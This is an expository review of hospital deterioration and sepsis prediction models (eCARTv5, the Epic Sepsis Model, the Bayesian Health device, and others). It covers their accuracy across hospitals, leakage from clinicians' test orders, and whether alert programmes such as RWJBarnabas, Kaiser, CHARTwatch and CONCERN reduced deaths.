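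Comparing two scores by their share of correct alerts is informative only when both catch a similar share of cases, because any team can raise the share of correct alerts by choosing a higher threshold and missing more patients. Joshi and colleagues report that 60% of their Wigan model's alerts were correct, against 16% for NEWS2 scores of 7 or more. The far bigger advantage this suggests may partly reflect the choice of threshold.

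### The Danish count of deaths

The Danish study, *Complex models, marginal benefits*, examines how much better ranking helps in practice. It covers fifteen hospitals from 2018 to 2023. The final version, published in The Lancet Digital Health in 2026, includes 2,080,765 admissions, according to Yesil. The researchers tried to predict death within 24 hours and left out transfers. Their machine-learning model uses gradient-boosted trees, as eCARTv5 does. Its inputs are vital signs, age, sex, blood tests and a numerical summary of each patient's medical history. The model reached an AUROC of 0.932, compared with 0.902 for NEWS.

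To turn accuracy into usefulness, the researchers calculated net benefit, which subtracts false alarms from correct alerts at a fixed rate of exchange. The rate depends on *t*, the level of risk at which staff would want to act:

net benefit = (correct alerts − false alerts × *t* / (1 − *t*)) / number of patients

If staff think any patient with at least a 5% risk of dying is worth seeing, the risk threshold *t* is 0.05, and they accept 19 false alarms for each correct alert. Each false alarm therefore offsets one nineteenth of a correct alert.

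In the paper's final version, the model's largest advantage over NEWS at any value of *t* tested was equivalent to identifying 1.9 more deaths per 10,000 patients with no extra false alarms (1.8 in the preprint). With *t* at 5%, an advantage of that size is also equivalent to identifying the same deaths with about 36 fewer false alarms per 10,000 patients.

The gain is much larger among patients with a NEWS of 7 or more (78.1 per 10,000, against 0.9 at 4 or below), partly because deaths are far more common among them, so there are more to detect. The comparison also puts NEWS at a disadvantage, because it can distinguish these patients only by differences among high scores, such as 7, 9 or 12, while the model can still use blood tests and medical history. The group is also small. At Yale, 1.8% of scores were 7 or more, and a similar share in Denmark would be consistent with an overall gain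 as low as 1.9 per 10,000.

A much simpler change to the points table also helped. The researchers removed blood pressure and temperature from NEWS, which lowered its AUROC to 0.879, then added age and sex, which raised it to 0.908, slightly above the full NEWS. Age, which NEWS2 leaves out, strongly predicts death, but some of those deaths are expected, and an alert cannot prevent them.

Treatment distorts most tests of warning scores, because when staff prevent a death or transfer after a useful warning, the test counts that warning as a false alarm. A model trained on such records may even learn to classify successfully treated patients as never having been in danger. Danish staff use NEWS to decide whom to treat, so the distortion would probably affect NEWS most.

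The researchers addressed this with propensity score weighting. A propensity score is the estimated probability that a patient with certain characteristics will receive a treatment. Analysts usually give extra weight to untreated patients who resemble treated ones. If staff treat eight out of every ten patients with a particular set of readings, each of the two untreated patients counts five times, so together they represent all ten. This method estimates how well each score would have predicted death if nobody had intervened.

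The method relies on the record showing why staff treated one patient and not another, and Yesil points out that it cannot fully account for bedside decisions nobody wrote down. The two untreated patients, whose influence the weighting multiplies, may also be unusual. Doctors may have agreed with them that intensive treatment would not help, in which case they were likely to die anyway.

### How far the Yale and Danish results conflict

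The studies barely conflict on ranking. One minus the AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a case with deterioration below one without it, counting ties as half.

| | eCARTv5 validation, stored records | Yale | Denmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Death or transfer | Death or transfer | Death |
| Pairs in the wrong order, NEWS | 23.4% | 17.1% | 9.8% |
| Pairs in the wrong order, machine learning | 16.6% | 10.5% | 6.8% |
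| Share of NEWS errors removed | 29% | 39% | 31% |

In all three studies, machine learning makes roughly a third fewer ranking errors than NEWS. The gap between the two AUROCs is narrower in Denmark largely because NEWS already predicts death well, leaving fewer errors to remove. *Comparison of Early Warning Scoring Systems for Hospitalized Patients*, which covers 1.5 million stays at 28 American hospitals, also found that bedside scores ranked patients better for death alone than for death or transfer combined.

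Transfer to intensive care, unlike death, is a clinician's decision, and some of eCARTv5's inputs reflect what clinicians already suspect. Churpek and colleagues note that staff tend to order blood gas and lactate tests only for patients who are actively deteriorating. eCARTv5 may therefore predict transfers well partly because it picks up what doctors were already about to do. This cannot be the whole explanation, because at Yale eCARTv5 also beat the other five scores when the researchers counted only deaths.

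The two studies seem to differ most in practical benefit, mainly because the Danish outcome, death, is much rarer than the deterioration predicted at Yale. At Yale's upper threshold, eCARTv5 produced about 12 more correct alerts than NEWS per 10,000 scores and about 8 more false ones. On the Danish scale, with *t* at 5% or 10%, that is a net gain of between 11 and 12, about six times the Danish maximum. However, about 110 of every 10,000 Yale scores preceded a deterioration, while in eCARTv5's live test about 20 in 10,000 came within 24 hours before a death. If the Danish rate was similar, each model's gain over NEWS equalled about a tenth of the events it was meant to predict.

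That calculation is rough and doesn't account for differences between the two models. eCARTv5 relies heavily on the highest and lowest readings of the past day, whereas the Danish model adds medical history, and either might perform differently on the other's patients. Still, the figures show that the Danish result does not prove that machine learning adds no accuracy, nor does the Yale result prove that it would save many lives. Much of the benefit at Yale came from fewer unnecessary alerts for staff, which matters most to a hospital whose rapid response team is already stretched.

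## Whether accuracy holds in a new hospital

A model can keep much of its accuracy in new hospitals, as eCARTv5 did outside Illinois. The Epic Sepsis Model did much worse. It predicts sepsis rather than death or transfer to intensive care, but it uses the same kinds of records as a deterioration model, and independent researchers have tested its two versions on more than 300,000 hospital visits.

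### The Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan

Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. It uses logistic regression to calculate a score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes. Epic developed and tested it on 405,000 patient encounters and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, which had supplied none of the training data. They defined sepsis by criteria from Medicare and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and included only scores from before sepsis began. The model's AUROC was 0.63.

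At a threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%). Only 843 of these involved sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one case. The model missed the other 1,709 septic patients (67%). Only 183 of the 2,552 septic patients were both flagged by the model and late to receive antibiotics, so the model added little to what staff were already doing.

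Epic disputed the findings in a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It said the researchers had skipped the tuning that a hospital should do before launch. It also said that a threshold of 6 suits a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, while ward doctors and nurses need a higher one. Epic described the 183 patients as people whom staff might otherwise have missed. The complaint about tuning is reasonable, but the complaint about the threshold is a weak defense, because at a higher threshold the model would have missed even more septic patients and its AUROC would still have been 0.63.

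The definition of sepsis, rather than the change of hospital, probably explains some of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's. Epic identified cases by billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong. He objected that a model built this way predicts when clinicians will recognise sepsis, and clinicians miss some cases.

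### The updated model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still ran the original.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 visits to four health systems, each of which had tuned the new version before launch. They set each site's threshold so that the model found 60% of septic patients.

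| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, new version | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that finds 60% of septic patients | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Sepsis that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |

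Accuracy depended about as much on the hospital as on the version of the model. The new version did better than the old one at every site when both were tested on the same patients. But the old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across sites, and at its best site it ranked patients better than the new version did at Michigan.

The thresholds vary even more. A threshold of 14 at Michigan and one of 37 at Emory each identified 60% of cases, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more patients than it expected, or overwhelm its staff with alerts. Even with a local threshold, Wong and colleagues estimate that staff would handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis in the following 12 hours.

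The 60% also leaves out patients who became septic in the first hour of a visit, before the laboratory had reported a complete blood count. The researchers excluded them because the model is unreliable in that hour without the count. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. Counting them as missed lowers sensitivity there to about 42%, although software could hardly have given much warning for patients who were septic almost on arrival.

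In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the new version without local tuning at three Boston-area hospitals. Using the highest score from each stay, they found an AUROC of 0.86, which suggests an untuned model can still rank patients well. When they assessed the scores hour by hour, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and only 4% of alerts were correct.

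The four-system study found a smaller drop, to between 0.75 and 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours, when it counted every score. Tuning may explain part of the difference. The test method probably matters too, because the Boston team compared patients only with others at the same hour of their stay. Sepsis and high scores are both more common soon after arrival, so a model can do better on a test that pools all hours by scoring new arrivals higher than patients who have been in hospital for days.

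### Why the same model performs differently

Patients differ between hospitals, which can affect a model's accuracy. The new Epic model did best where most sepsis began in the emergency department, and Wong and colleagues suggest that infections acquired outside hospital are easier to predict than those that develop during a complicated stay. Measured accuracy also depends on which patients are included. At Emory and MetroHealth, half of all visits lasted about five hours or less, and many of those patients were probably at very low risk. Ranking a septic patient above someone with a sprained ankle is easy, so an AUROC of 0.92 across all visits does not show that the model works that well on a ward.

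Hospitals also use billing codes in different ways, so a model trained on them partly learns local billing habits. Laboratory testing practices differ too. At one hospital, doctors may order a lactate test, which can reveal that tissues are short of oxygen, only when they suspect sepsis. At another, a protocol may require the test for every patient with a fever. A lactate order in the record is therefore a strong warning sign at the first hospital but a weak one at the second.

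Rules for admission to intensive care cause a similar problem for deterioration models. Suppose one hospital sends every patient on high-flow oxygen to intensive care and another treats them on a respiratory ward. A patient with the same readings would then count as having deteriorated in the first hospital but as having had an uneventful stay in the second. A model trained in the first would seem to raise false alarms in the second, even if the ward staff there agreed that the patients were very ill.

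If the hospitals differ only in how common deterioration is, a simple correction can restore calibration. Odds are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen:

corrected odds = predicted odds × (local event odds / original event odds)

If 4% of patients deteriorated in the training data and 2% do locally, correcting for the difference lowers a predicted risk of 10% to about 5%. The correction changes every risk in the same direction and doesn't change how patients are ranked. It can't help if an input, such as a lactate order, has a different meaning in the new hospital.

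### When a model picks up clinicians' suspicion

A model that uses test orders or treatments as inputs may detect what staff already know. Suppose a nurse becomes worried at 2 p.m. and a doctor orders blood cultures, which test for bacteria in the blood, at 2.20. The order raises the model's score, and an alert appears at 2.40. The patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 5 p.m. In a standard evaluation, this would count as a warning of more than two hours, although the doctor acted 20 minutes before the alert.

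Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, checked how much this affects the original Epic model. Using 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, they calculated its accuracy three times, counting only scores from before a progressively earlier cut-off. The earliest cut-off was the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test.

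| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first relevant order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the septic stays, a clinician placed one of these orders before the patient met the criteria. Before any such order, the model ranked patients no better than chance.

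The Epic model's AUROC probably fell from 0.62 to 0.47 partly because the earlier cut-off left it with less information. The typical septic patient had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at that point, compared with 79 when they met the sepsis criteria. Kamran and colleagues built a comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. This drop of 0.09 compares with 0.15 for the Epic model, so earlier, sparser data could explain more than half of the Epic model's drop. The rest is consistent with the model relying on what clinicians did once they suspected sepsis, and the original model did include antibiotics among its inputs.

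Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that hospitals using the model had reported fewer sepsis deaths and faster antibiotics, but those results don't show whether the model ranks patients accurately before staff act. The new version did much better at this. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, its AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90, at most 0.03 lower than without that restriction.

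Patients can meet the formal criteria for sepsis well after clinicians would start treatment. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of real cases and chose when to start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, the consensus definition that many models use as a training label. A warning two hours before the patient meets Sepsis-3, typical at Emory, could therefore come well after a doctor studying the same record would have started treatment.

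Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, argue that the usual checks for leakage miss this problem. Leakage occurs when a model uses information that did not yet exist at the time of the prediction, such as a discharge code. A culture order passes the check because it was already in the record. The paper cites an analysis of about 43 million hospitalisations in which models that used only administrative data and care-team activity, without vital signs or laboratory results, performed almost as well as models built on full records.

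They propose tracing each important input to its origin and choosing in advance an observable sign that staff suspect a problem, such as the first note of suspicion. Researchers then test the model on scores from before that sign, and repeat the test with other plausible signs. Even this can't prove that the model detected deterioration before staff did, because a worried nurse may already be taking readings more often before writing anything down. The paper is a viewpoint with no new data, but its distinction is useful for a buyer. A model that depends on test orders may still help staff decide which of their suspected cases to see first, but a hospital that wants to find patients nobody is worried about needs evidence that the model works before tests are ordered.

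The Yale researchers left this question open for deterioration models. One way to answer it is to count only the scores recorded before the first call to the rapid response team or the first unplanned lactate test.

### How treatment changes the result

Once alerts go live, successful treatment can greatly distort a model's measured accuracy, a problem the Danish researchers tried to correct. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients will be transferred to intensive care unless staff intervene, and the model flags 70 of them along with 130 other patients. If nobody sees the alerts, the model's sensitivity is 70% and its positive predictive value is 35%. Now suppose staff see the alerts and treat 30 of the 70 on the ward, preventing their transfer. The records then contain 70 transfers, 40 of them after an alert. Sensitivity appears to be 57% and positive predictive value 20%, although the model gave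 the same alerts.

In sepsis studies, alerts can instead make a model look better than it is. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the Sepsis-3 definition uses those orders as evidence of infection, so a flagged patient becomes more likely to count as septic. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results. They found no change in sepsis rates after the new version went live, but this is only partly reassuring because alerts from the old version could already have influenced the earlier rates.

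Silent running avoids both errors by computing live scores that staff do not see. The Boston hospitals were running Epic's new model this way when Tuttle and colleagues collected their data. Ordinary care still affects the results, because staff treat patients they are worried about and respond to bedside scores.

### A cleared device that missed its target

In April 2026, the FDA cleared a sepsis model that the New York company Bayesian Health developed from a system built at Johns Hopkins University. Innolitics' *Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device* (2026) reproduces the company's summary, which describes a test on 7,732 visits to four hospitals. A computer first set aside visits with no sign of infection and related organ damage. Doctors then reviewed the rest, without seeing the computer's results, and judged whether and when each patient had become septic. They also checked a sample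 of the visits that the computer had set aside. This method is slower than using billing codes, but it does not depend on how a hospital bills.

The device flagged 185 of the 233 visits that the doctors judged septic, a positive agreement of 79.4% (95% confidence interval 74.2% to 84.6%). Positive agreement is the equivalent of sensitivity when the reference is expert judgement. Among the 7,499 visits without sepsis, the device raised no flag in 89.5%.

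The company had set a target of 80% in advance for the lower limit of the confidence interval. The result for visits without sepsis met the target, with a lower limit of 88.8%. The result for visits with sepsis (positive agreement) did not, with a lower limit of 74.2% and an estimate just below 80%. By a rough calculation, the device would have had to flag about 198 of the 233 septic visits to meet the target.

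The summary reports the shortfall but says that "the totality of device performance" was enough to show equivalence to a device already on the market, the Sepsis ImmunoScore. Part of that argument concerned how often individual flags were correct, which was 221 times out of 1,895, a positive predictive value of 11.7%. The older device is for patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis and have ordered a blood culture, so sepsis is more common among them. The new one covers all adult patients, about 3% of whom had sepsis. After allowing for this difference, the summary treats the two devices' performance as equivalent. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) records the decision as "substantially equivalent". This does not mean that the device met its own accuracy target, so a hospital should read the summary before relying on the clearance.

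A flag also counted as correct if it came as late as 24 hours after sepsis began, so the 79.4% does not show how often the device warned staff in advance. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* reports the company's claim that this is the first cleared AI device to detect sepsis before clinicians suspect it. The FDA cleared the device for patients not suspected of having sepsis, but the accuracy figures do not separate those patients from the others. The device's 115 inputs include medications and requests for specialist advice, both of which a doctor may order after suspecting sepsis.

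### What a hospital can test for itself

Two checklists cover parts of local testing. TRIPOD+AI (2024) sets out what researchers should report about a prediction model, and DECIDE-AI (2022) does the same for early tests of AI decision support in live care. Neither is a set of instructions for hospitals, so the order of the steps below is an inference from the evidence.

| Step | What the hospital learns | Where the step comes from |
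|---|---|---|
| Test on past local records | Ranking, misses and false alarms among its own patients | Wong and colleagues recommend local validation; TRIPOD+AI covers the reporting |
| Silent running | Whether live data arrive on time, and how many alerts staff would receive | Yang and colleagues recommend it |
| Calibration check | Whether predicted risks match local rates | TRIPOD+AI covers the reporting of calibration |
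| Threshold set by staff capacity | How many misses the hospital must accept to keep alerts manageable | Inference |
| Limited launch | How staff respond and what goes wrong | DECIDE-AI covers the reporting; starting on a few wards is inference |
| Repeat tests after changes | Whether accuracy has shifted | Inference |

The first two tests need enough deteriorations to be informative. With 100 deteriorations and a sensitivity of 50%, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from about 40% to 60%. At Yale's rate of 4.6%, a hospital would need about 2,200 admissions to see 100 deteriorations, so a small hospital might have to run the model silently for several months.

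Staff capacity is easiest to judge in patients per day. At the three Boston hospitals combined, the threshold of 25 that Epic recommended for a first evaluation would have flagged about 58 patients a day, about eight of whom would have gone on to develop sepsis. If a nurse spent 15 minutes reviewing each patient, the reviews would take more than 14 hours a day. A hospital without that time would have to raise the threshold and find fewer cases, or review patients more quickly.

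During a silent run, a hospital can also test its planned rule for muting alerts by applying it to the scores and counting how many useful alerts it would remove. Wong and colleagues recommend suppressing repeat alerts and found that an eight-hour pause after each alert greatly reduced the total. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same pause, the hour-by-hour AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53. They think that early false alarms silenced later alerts for patients who were about to become septic.

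During a limited launch, staff see the scores for the first time, and the hospital can record how many visits staff make, how many are unnecessary and whether alerts reach the right person. Accuracy figures from this stage are harder to interpret because staff are now treating flagged patients. To find out whether the alerts help, the hospital needs a comparison, such as similar wards that do not yet receive them.

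Hospitals should retest a model after a software update, a new laboratory protocol, a change in intensive care admissions policy, or a sudden change in patients like the one the pandemic brought to Michigan. Wong and colleagues note that there is no standard way to separate a real loss of accuracy from changes in how clinicians behave. A hospital switching to a new version can at least run it alongside the old one. The four health systems kept calculating the old Epic scores in the background after they switched, so the researchers could compare both versions on the same patients.

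## Whether alerts reduce deaths

Several large alert programmes have reported fewer deaths among their patients than among similar patients whose staff received no alerts, and one of them assigned hospital units at random. Two smaller trials in St Louis found no reduction. Most of these programmes introduced a new score and a new way of responding to it together, so their results apply to the score and response combined.

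### From an alert to a saved life

An alert can prevent a death only if staff have not already recognised the problem, someone responds in time, and treatment at that point changes the outcome. As an invented example, suppose 100 ward patients will die unless their care changes. The model flags 70 of them, but staff are already treating 40 of those as seriously ill. A team reaches 20 of the other 30 in time, and earlier treatment saves five of them.

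If the hospital bought a better model that flagged 80 of the 100 patients, and every later step worked at the same rate as before, it would save between five and six lives. If it kept the old model but got a team to all 30 patients in time, it would save seven or eight. Accuracy tests would detect only the first improvement, because they measure how well the model flags patients and not what happens afterward.

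### How researchers measure the benefit

The simplest study compares deaths before and after a hospital introduces an alert system. Other changes in the same period, such as in staffing, the severity of winter infections or sepsis treatment, can also affect deaths. Hospitals may also buy an alert system after an unusually bad year, in which case deaths would probably have fallen anyway.

A comparison group helps separate the effect of alerts from other causes of a fall in deaths. If deaths fall by five per 1,000 on wards with alerts and by two per 1,000 on similar wards without them, the alerts can account for at most three of the five. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that deaths would have followed the same trend on both sets of wards without the alerts.

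In a stepped rollout, hospitals start using alerts on different dates, and those still waiting serve as the comparison. For example, a hospital that starts in July can be compared with one that already had alerts in the spring. The design is strong if researchers randomize the order. If managers start with the best-prepared hospitals instead, those hospitals may already have been improving faster than the others.

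A cluster-randomised trial assigns whole wards or hospitals to alerts or usual care. Randomising individual patients is simpler, but a nurse who gets an alert about one patient may start to watch the others more closely too. The price of using whole wards is a loss of statistical information, because patients on the same ward resemble each other. Statisticians express the loss as a design effect:

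design effect = 1 + (patients per ward − 1) × intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation measures how alike patients on one ward are, from 0 (no more alike than any others) to 1 (identical). When wards are large, even a tiny correlation reduces the information a trial provides. With 810 patients per ward and a correlation of 0.002, the design effect is about 2.6, so 60,000 patients provide only as much information as 23,000 randomised individually.

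### The New Jersey programme

Nahass and colleagues published the RWJBarnabas study in NEJM AI in July 2026. It covers 11 hospitals. *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* (Perry, 2026) divides them into two academic centres, six community teaching hospitals and three hospitals without trainees.

*RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) describes an alert system based on the Epic Deterioration Index, which uses 31 items from the patient's record and recalculates every 15 minutes. Scores below 30 appear in green, the middle range in yellow and scores from about 60 in red. A red score sends a notification to the phones of the rapid response team. The software withholds it if the patient is already receiving intensive or comfort care, or has had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours.

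The study followed 10,803 patients before the programme and 12,329 after it, all of whom had a score that reached 60. The share who died in hospital fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. The odds ratio for death, adjusted for differences between the patients, was 0.82 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 0.91).

The unadjusted odds ratio is 0.76, so measured differences between the two groups explain about a quarter of the apparent improvement. Patients who reached 60 after the launch were, on average, at somewhat lower risk to begin with. The adjustment accounts only for differences the researchers could measure, and there may have been others.

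As a check, the researchers looked at patients who scored 55 to 59, just too low to trigger the notification. Their adjusted odds ratio of death was 0.99, almost no change. If better staffing or a milder winter had caused the fall in deaths, deaths should have fallen in this group too. The result also counts against a general upward drift in scores. If the index had started giving everyone a few extra points, healthier patients would have moved into both this group and the group that triggered notifications, and death rates would have fallen in both.

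The comparison is less able to account for changes that affect only the sickest patients. Intensive care may have improved, and many patients who reach 60 end up there. Nurses who know that a red score brings a team may also take readings more often when they are worried, which makes them more likely to catch a brief rise to 60. Patients with one short peak are probably less likely to die than patients who stay above 60 for days, so including more of them would lower the death rate among patients who reach 60 without saving anyone. The number of these patients rose by 14%, which may reflect more frequent readings, a longer study period or more admissions.

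The study could also understate the benefit. If staff treated patients with scores in the fifties early enough to keep them below 60, the patients who still reached 60 would be sicker than before. Counting deaths among all admissions, whatever their score, would avoid both biases.

RWJBarnabas Health credits staff education and greater awareness as well as the alerts. But patients scoring 55 to 59 presumably had many of the same nurses, with the same training. If education alone had saved lives, these patients should have benefited somewhat too. This suggests that the automatic notification helped, unless the training mainly taught staff to act on red scores.

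The size of the effect is hard to explain by extra visits alone. Applied to the 12,329 patients after launch, the adjusted odds ratio implies about 400 fewer deaths. The team attended 37.5% of stays, up from 25.3%, which is about 1,500 more stays than at the old rate. If those visits account for the whole benefit, roughly one in four prevented a death, or one in eight at the end of the confidence interval closest to no effect. Either would be a high rate for a bedside assessment. Some of the benefit may have come from reaching patients sooner whom the team would have seen anyway, and the estimate may also overstate the benefit.

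Hospital deaths can also fall without anyone living longer. A team that arrives early may discuss hospice care sooner, and a patient who then dies in a hospice does not count as a hospital death. Intensive care transfers did not surge. Pennic treats this as proof that earlier visits prevent transfers, but it could equally mean that most of the extra visits changed little.

*Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) rates the evidence as level 2, or "Good", which seems fair for a study with a sensible comparison group but no randomisation. RWJBarnabas's success was already public in 2024, when Becker's Hospital Review reported a 15% fall in mortality there. A hospital group where deaths rose after it introduced alerts would have less reason to announce or publish the result, so published before-and-after studies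 are likely to show better results than the average launch.

### Nurses who screen the alerts at Kaiser

In Kaiser Permanente's Advance Alert Monitor programme, nurses working remotely review high-risk patients' records before contacting the rapid response team. The ward therefore receives a nurse's judgement along with the alert.

Kaiser introduced the programme at 19 hospitals in stages between August 2016 and February 2019. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* compared 15,487 stays in which a patient triggered an alert at a hospital using the system with 28,462 in which a patient would have triggered one at a hospital still waiting for it. Patients were less likely to die within 30 days of the alert with the programme running (adjusted relative risk 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90).

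This is stronger evidence than the New Jersey study for two reasons. The 30-day count includes patients who died after leaving hospital, so moving dying patients to a hospice would not lower it. The hospitals also started at different times, so the researchers could compare patients treated in the same period at hospitals that had started and hospitals that had not.

But Kaiser did not randomise the rollout, and more of the patients with alerts came from the later months, when care may have been better everywhere. The comparison patients also had no remote nurse, and an experienced nurse who reads the records of the sickest patients might help them even if a much cruder score had picked them out.

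### CHARTwatch in Toronto

CHARTwatch ran on the general internal medicine wards of St Michael's Hospital in Toronto from late 2020 to mid-2022. According to *From compute to care*, the software collected each patient's details, blood tests and vital signs every hour and assigned a risk group. It immediately sent high-risk alerts to phones carried by the medical teams and the charge nurse, who runs the ward during a shift. Doctors also saw the risk groups in the list they used to organise their work, and charge nurses received an email twice a day. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review of study designs, says that nurses used the information to decide whom to monitor and how to share out patients.

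Verma, Stukel and colleagues (2024) evaluated CHARTWatch in *Clinical evaluation of a machine learning–based early warning system for patient deterioration*. Among 13,649 admissions to general medicine, deaths outside palliative care fell from 2.1% before the launch to 1.6% after it, an adjusted relative risk of 0.74 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.00). Unity Health Toronto, the hospital group, announced this 26% relative reduction in *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024).

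In the same paper, Verma and colleagues made a more demanding comparison using 8,470 admissions to the heart, lung and kidney wards, which had no alerts. Deaths there fell from 2.1% to 1.9%. Subtracting that change leaves a difference of about three deaths per 1,000 admissions instead of five. The adjusted relative risk was 0.79, with a confidence interval from 0.53 to 1.18, so the data are consistent with anything from a 47% reduction in deaths to an 18% increase. The 26% figure in the announcement comes from the weaker comparison, which did not include these wards.

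The choice of outcome also needs care. The SGEM (2024), a critical appraisal of the study, lists palliative patients among the study's exclusions, which fits the aim of preventing unexpected deaths. But if a high-risk alert prompts a doctor to call the palliative care team earlier, a patient who dies anyway may no longer be counted. Reporting all deaths alongside the main outcome would show whether this had happened.

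### When more escalation counts as success

Two studies of the alerts themselves measured escalation, meaning a step up to more urgent or intensive care, and drew opposite lessons from it.

At Stanford, the Epic index alerted nurses and doctors together when a patient's score reached 65. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* used a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients just on either side of that threshold. These patients are probably much alike, but only those who reach 65 trigger an alert, so a sudden change in outcomes at that score is good evidence that the alert caused it.

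The 9,938 patients came from four general medicine units. At the threshold score of 65, the alert was associated with a fall of 10.4 percentage points in a combined outcome of rapid response call, transfer to intensive care or cardiac arrest. This estimate applies only to patients with scores near 65, not to those with much higher scores.

Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York instead regarded more escalation as a sign that the alerts worked. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes 2,740 patients on four units. The software created alerts for all of them, but only some patients' alerts were sent to their nurses and doctors or to a rapid response team. Patients whose alerts were sent were 43% more likely to receive escalated care and significantly less likely to die, according to HospiMedica's *AI-Generated Real-Time Alerts for Declining Health Speeds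 Up Treatment*. The patients with unsent alerts are a well-matched comparison group, but the study was not randomised, so the groups may have differed in their patients or staff.

The New Jersey programme could have looked harmful on Stanford's measure because it deliberately sent the rapid response team to more patients. A rapid response call may mean that ward staff missed something or that someone finally noticed it, so an increase could be good or bad. Deaths are rarer and take longer to study, but a fall in deaths is clearly an improvement.

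### The randomised CONCERN trial

The CONCERN trial, published in 2025, tested a model built on patterns in nurses' records, such as extra observations on a patient who worries them. The model's score appeared in the health record, where the whole care team could see it and decide what to do, and no dedicated team was assigned to respond to alerts.

Researchers randomised 74 units in two American health systems, half to the score and half to usual care, and followed about 60,000 admissions for a year. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients died in hospital on units with the score and 0.95% on the others, a difference of one death per 250 admissions. The adjusted hazard ratio, which compares the risk of death at any given time, was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.78). Stays were also shorter on units with the score.

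Randomisation removes the problem of changes over time, because both groups were studied over the same year. It also makes systematic differences between the groups unlikely, though not impossible with only 37 units in each. A cancer unit may have several times as many deaths as an orthopaedic one, and the result is based on roughly 450 deaths in total. The raw difference implies that the score prevented about four in ten of all deaths in hospital, a larger share than any other programme described here reported. That is surprisingly large for a score with no team attached, and a second trial could well find a smaller effect.

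However, unplanned transfers to intensive care were about 25% more common with the CONCERN score. Since deaths were less common, staff may have moved patients while treatment could still help. A hospital using the score would need enough intensive care beds for the extra transfers, and CONCERN would have appeared harmful in a study that counted transfers as failures.

### Trials that found no reduction in deaths

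NEJM Journal Watch notes that early-warning systems based on vital signs, laboratory tests and similar measurements have produced mixed results. Two trials at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St Louis were among the less encouraging. In the earlier trial, published in 2013, a computer alerted the ward's charge nurse when it identified a patient as high-risk. These patients were at much higher risk than the rest, but alerting the nurse did not reduce deaths or transfers to intensive care.

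The hospital then tested a stronger response, in which a rapid response nurse received the alert and assessed the patient. *A randomized trial of real-time automated clinical deterioration alerts sent to a rapid response team* (Kollef et al., 2014) covered 571 patients who had triggered an alert. Alerts were sent to the nurse for 286 of them and to nobody for the other 285. Of the patients whose alerts were sent, 7.3% died in hospital, compared with 7.7% of the others, and 17.8% were transferred to intensive care, compared with 18.2%. But the patients whose alerts were sent left hospital about a day sooner on average.

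The arrangement was much the same as in New Jersey, with an alert sent directly to the team. The trial recorded only 43 deaths, so its estimate is imprecise. The odds ratio of 0.95 suggests almost no effect on deaths, but the confidence interval runs from 0.51 to 1.76, which includes the 0.82 found in New Jersey. The trial therefore rules out a very large benefit but leaves a smaller, useful one possible.

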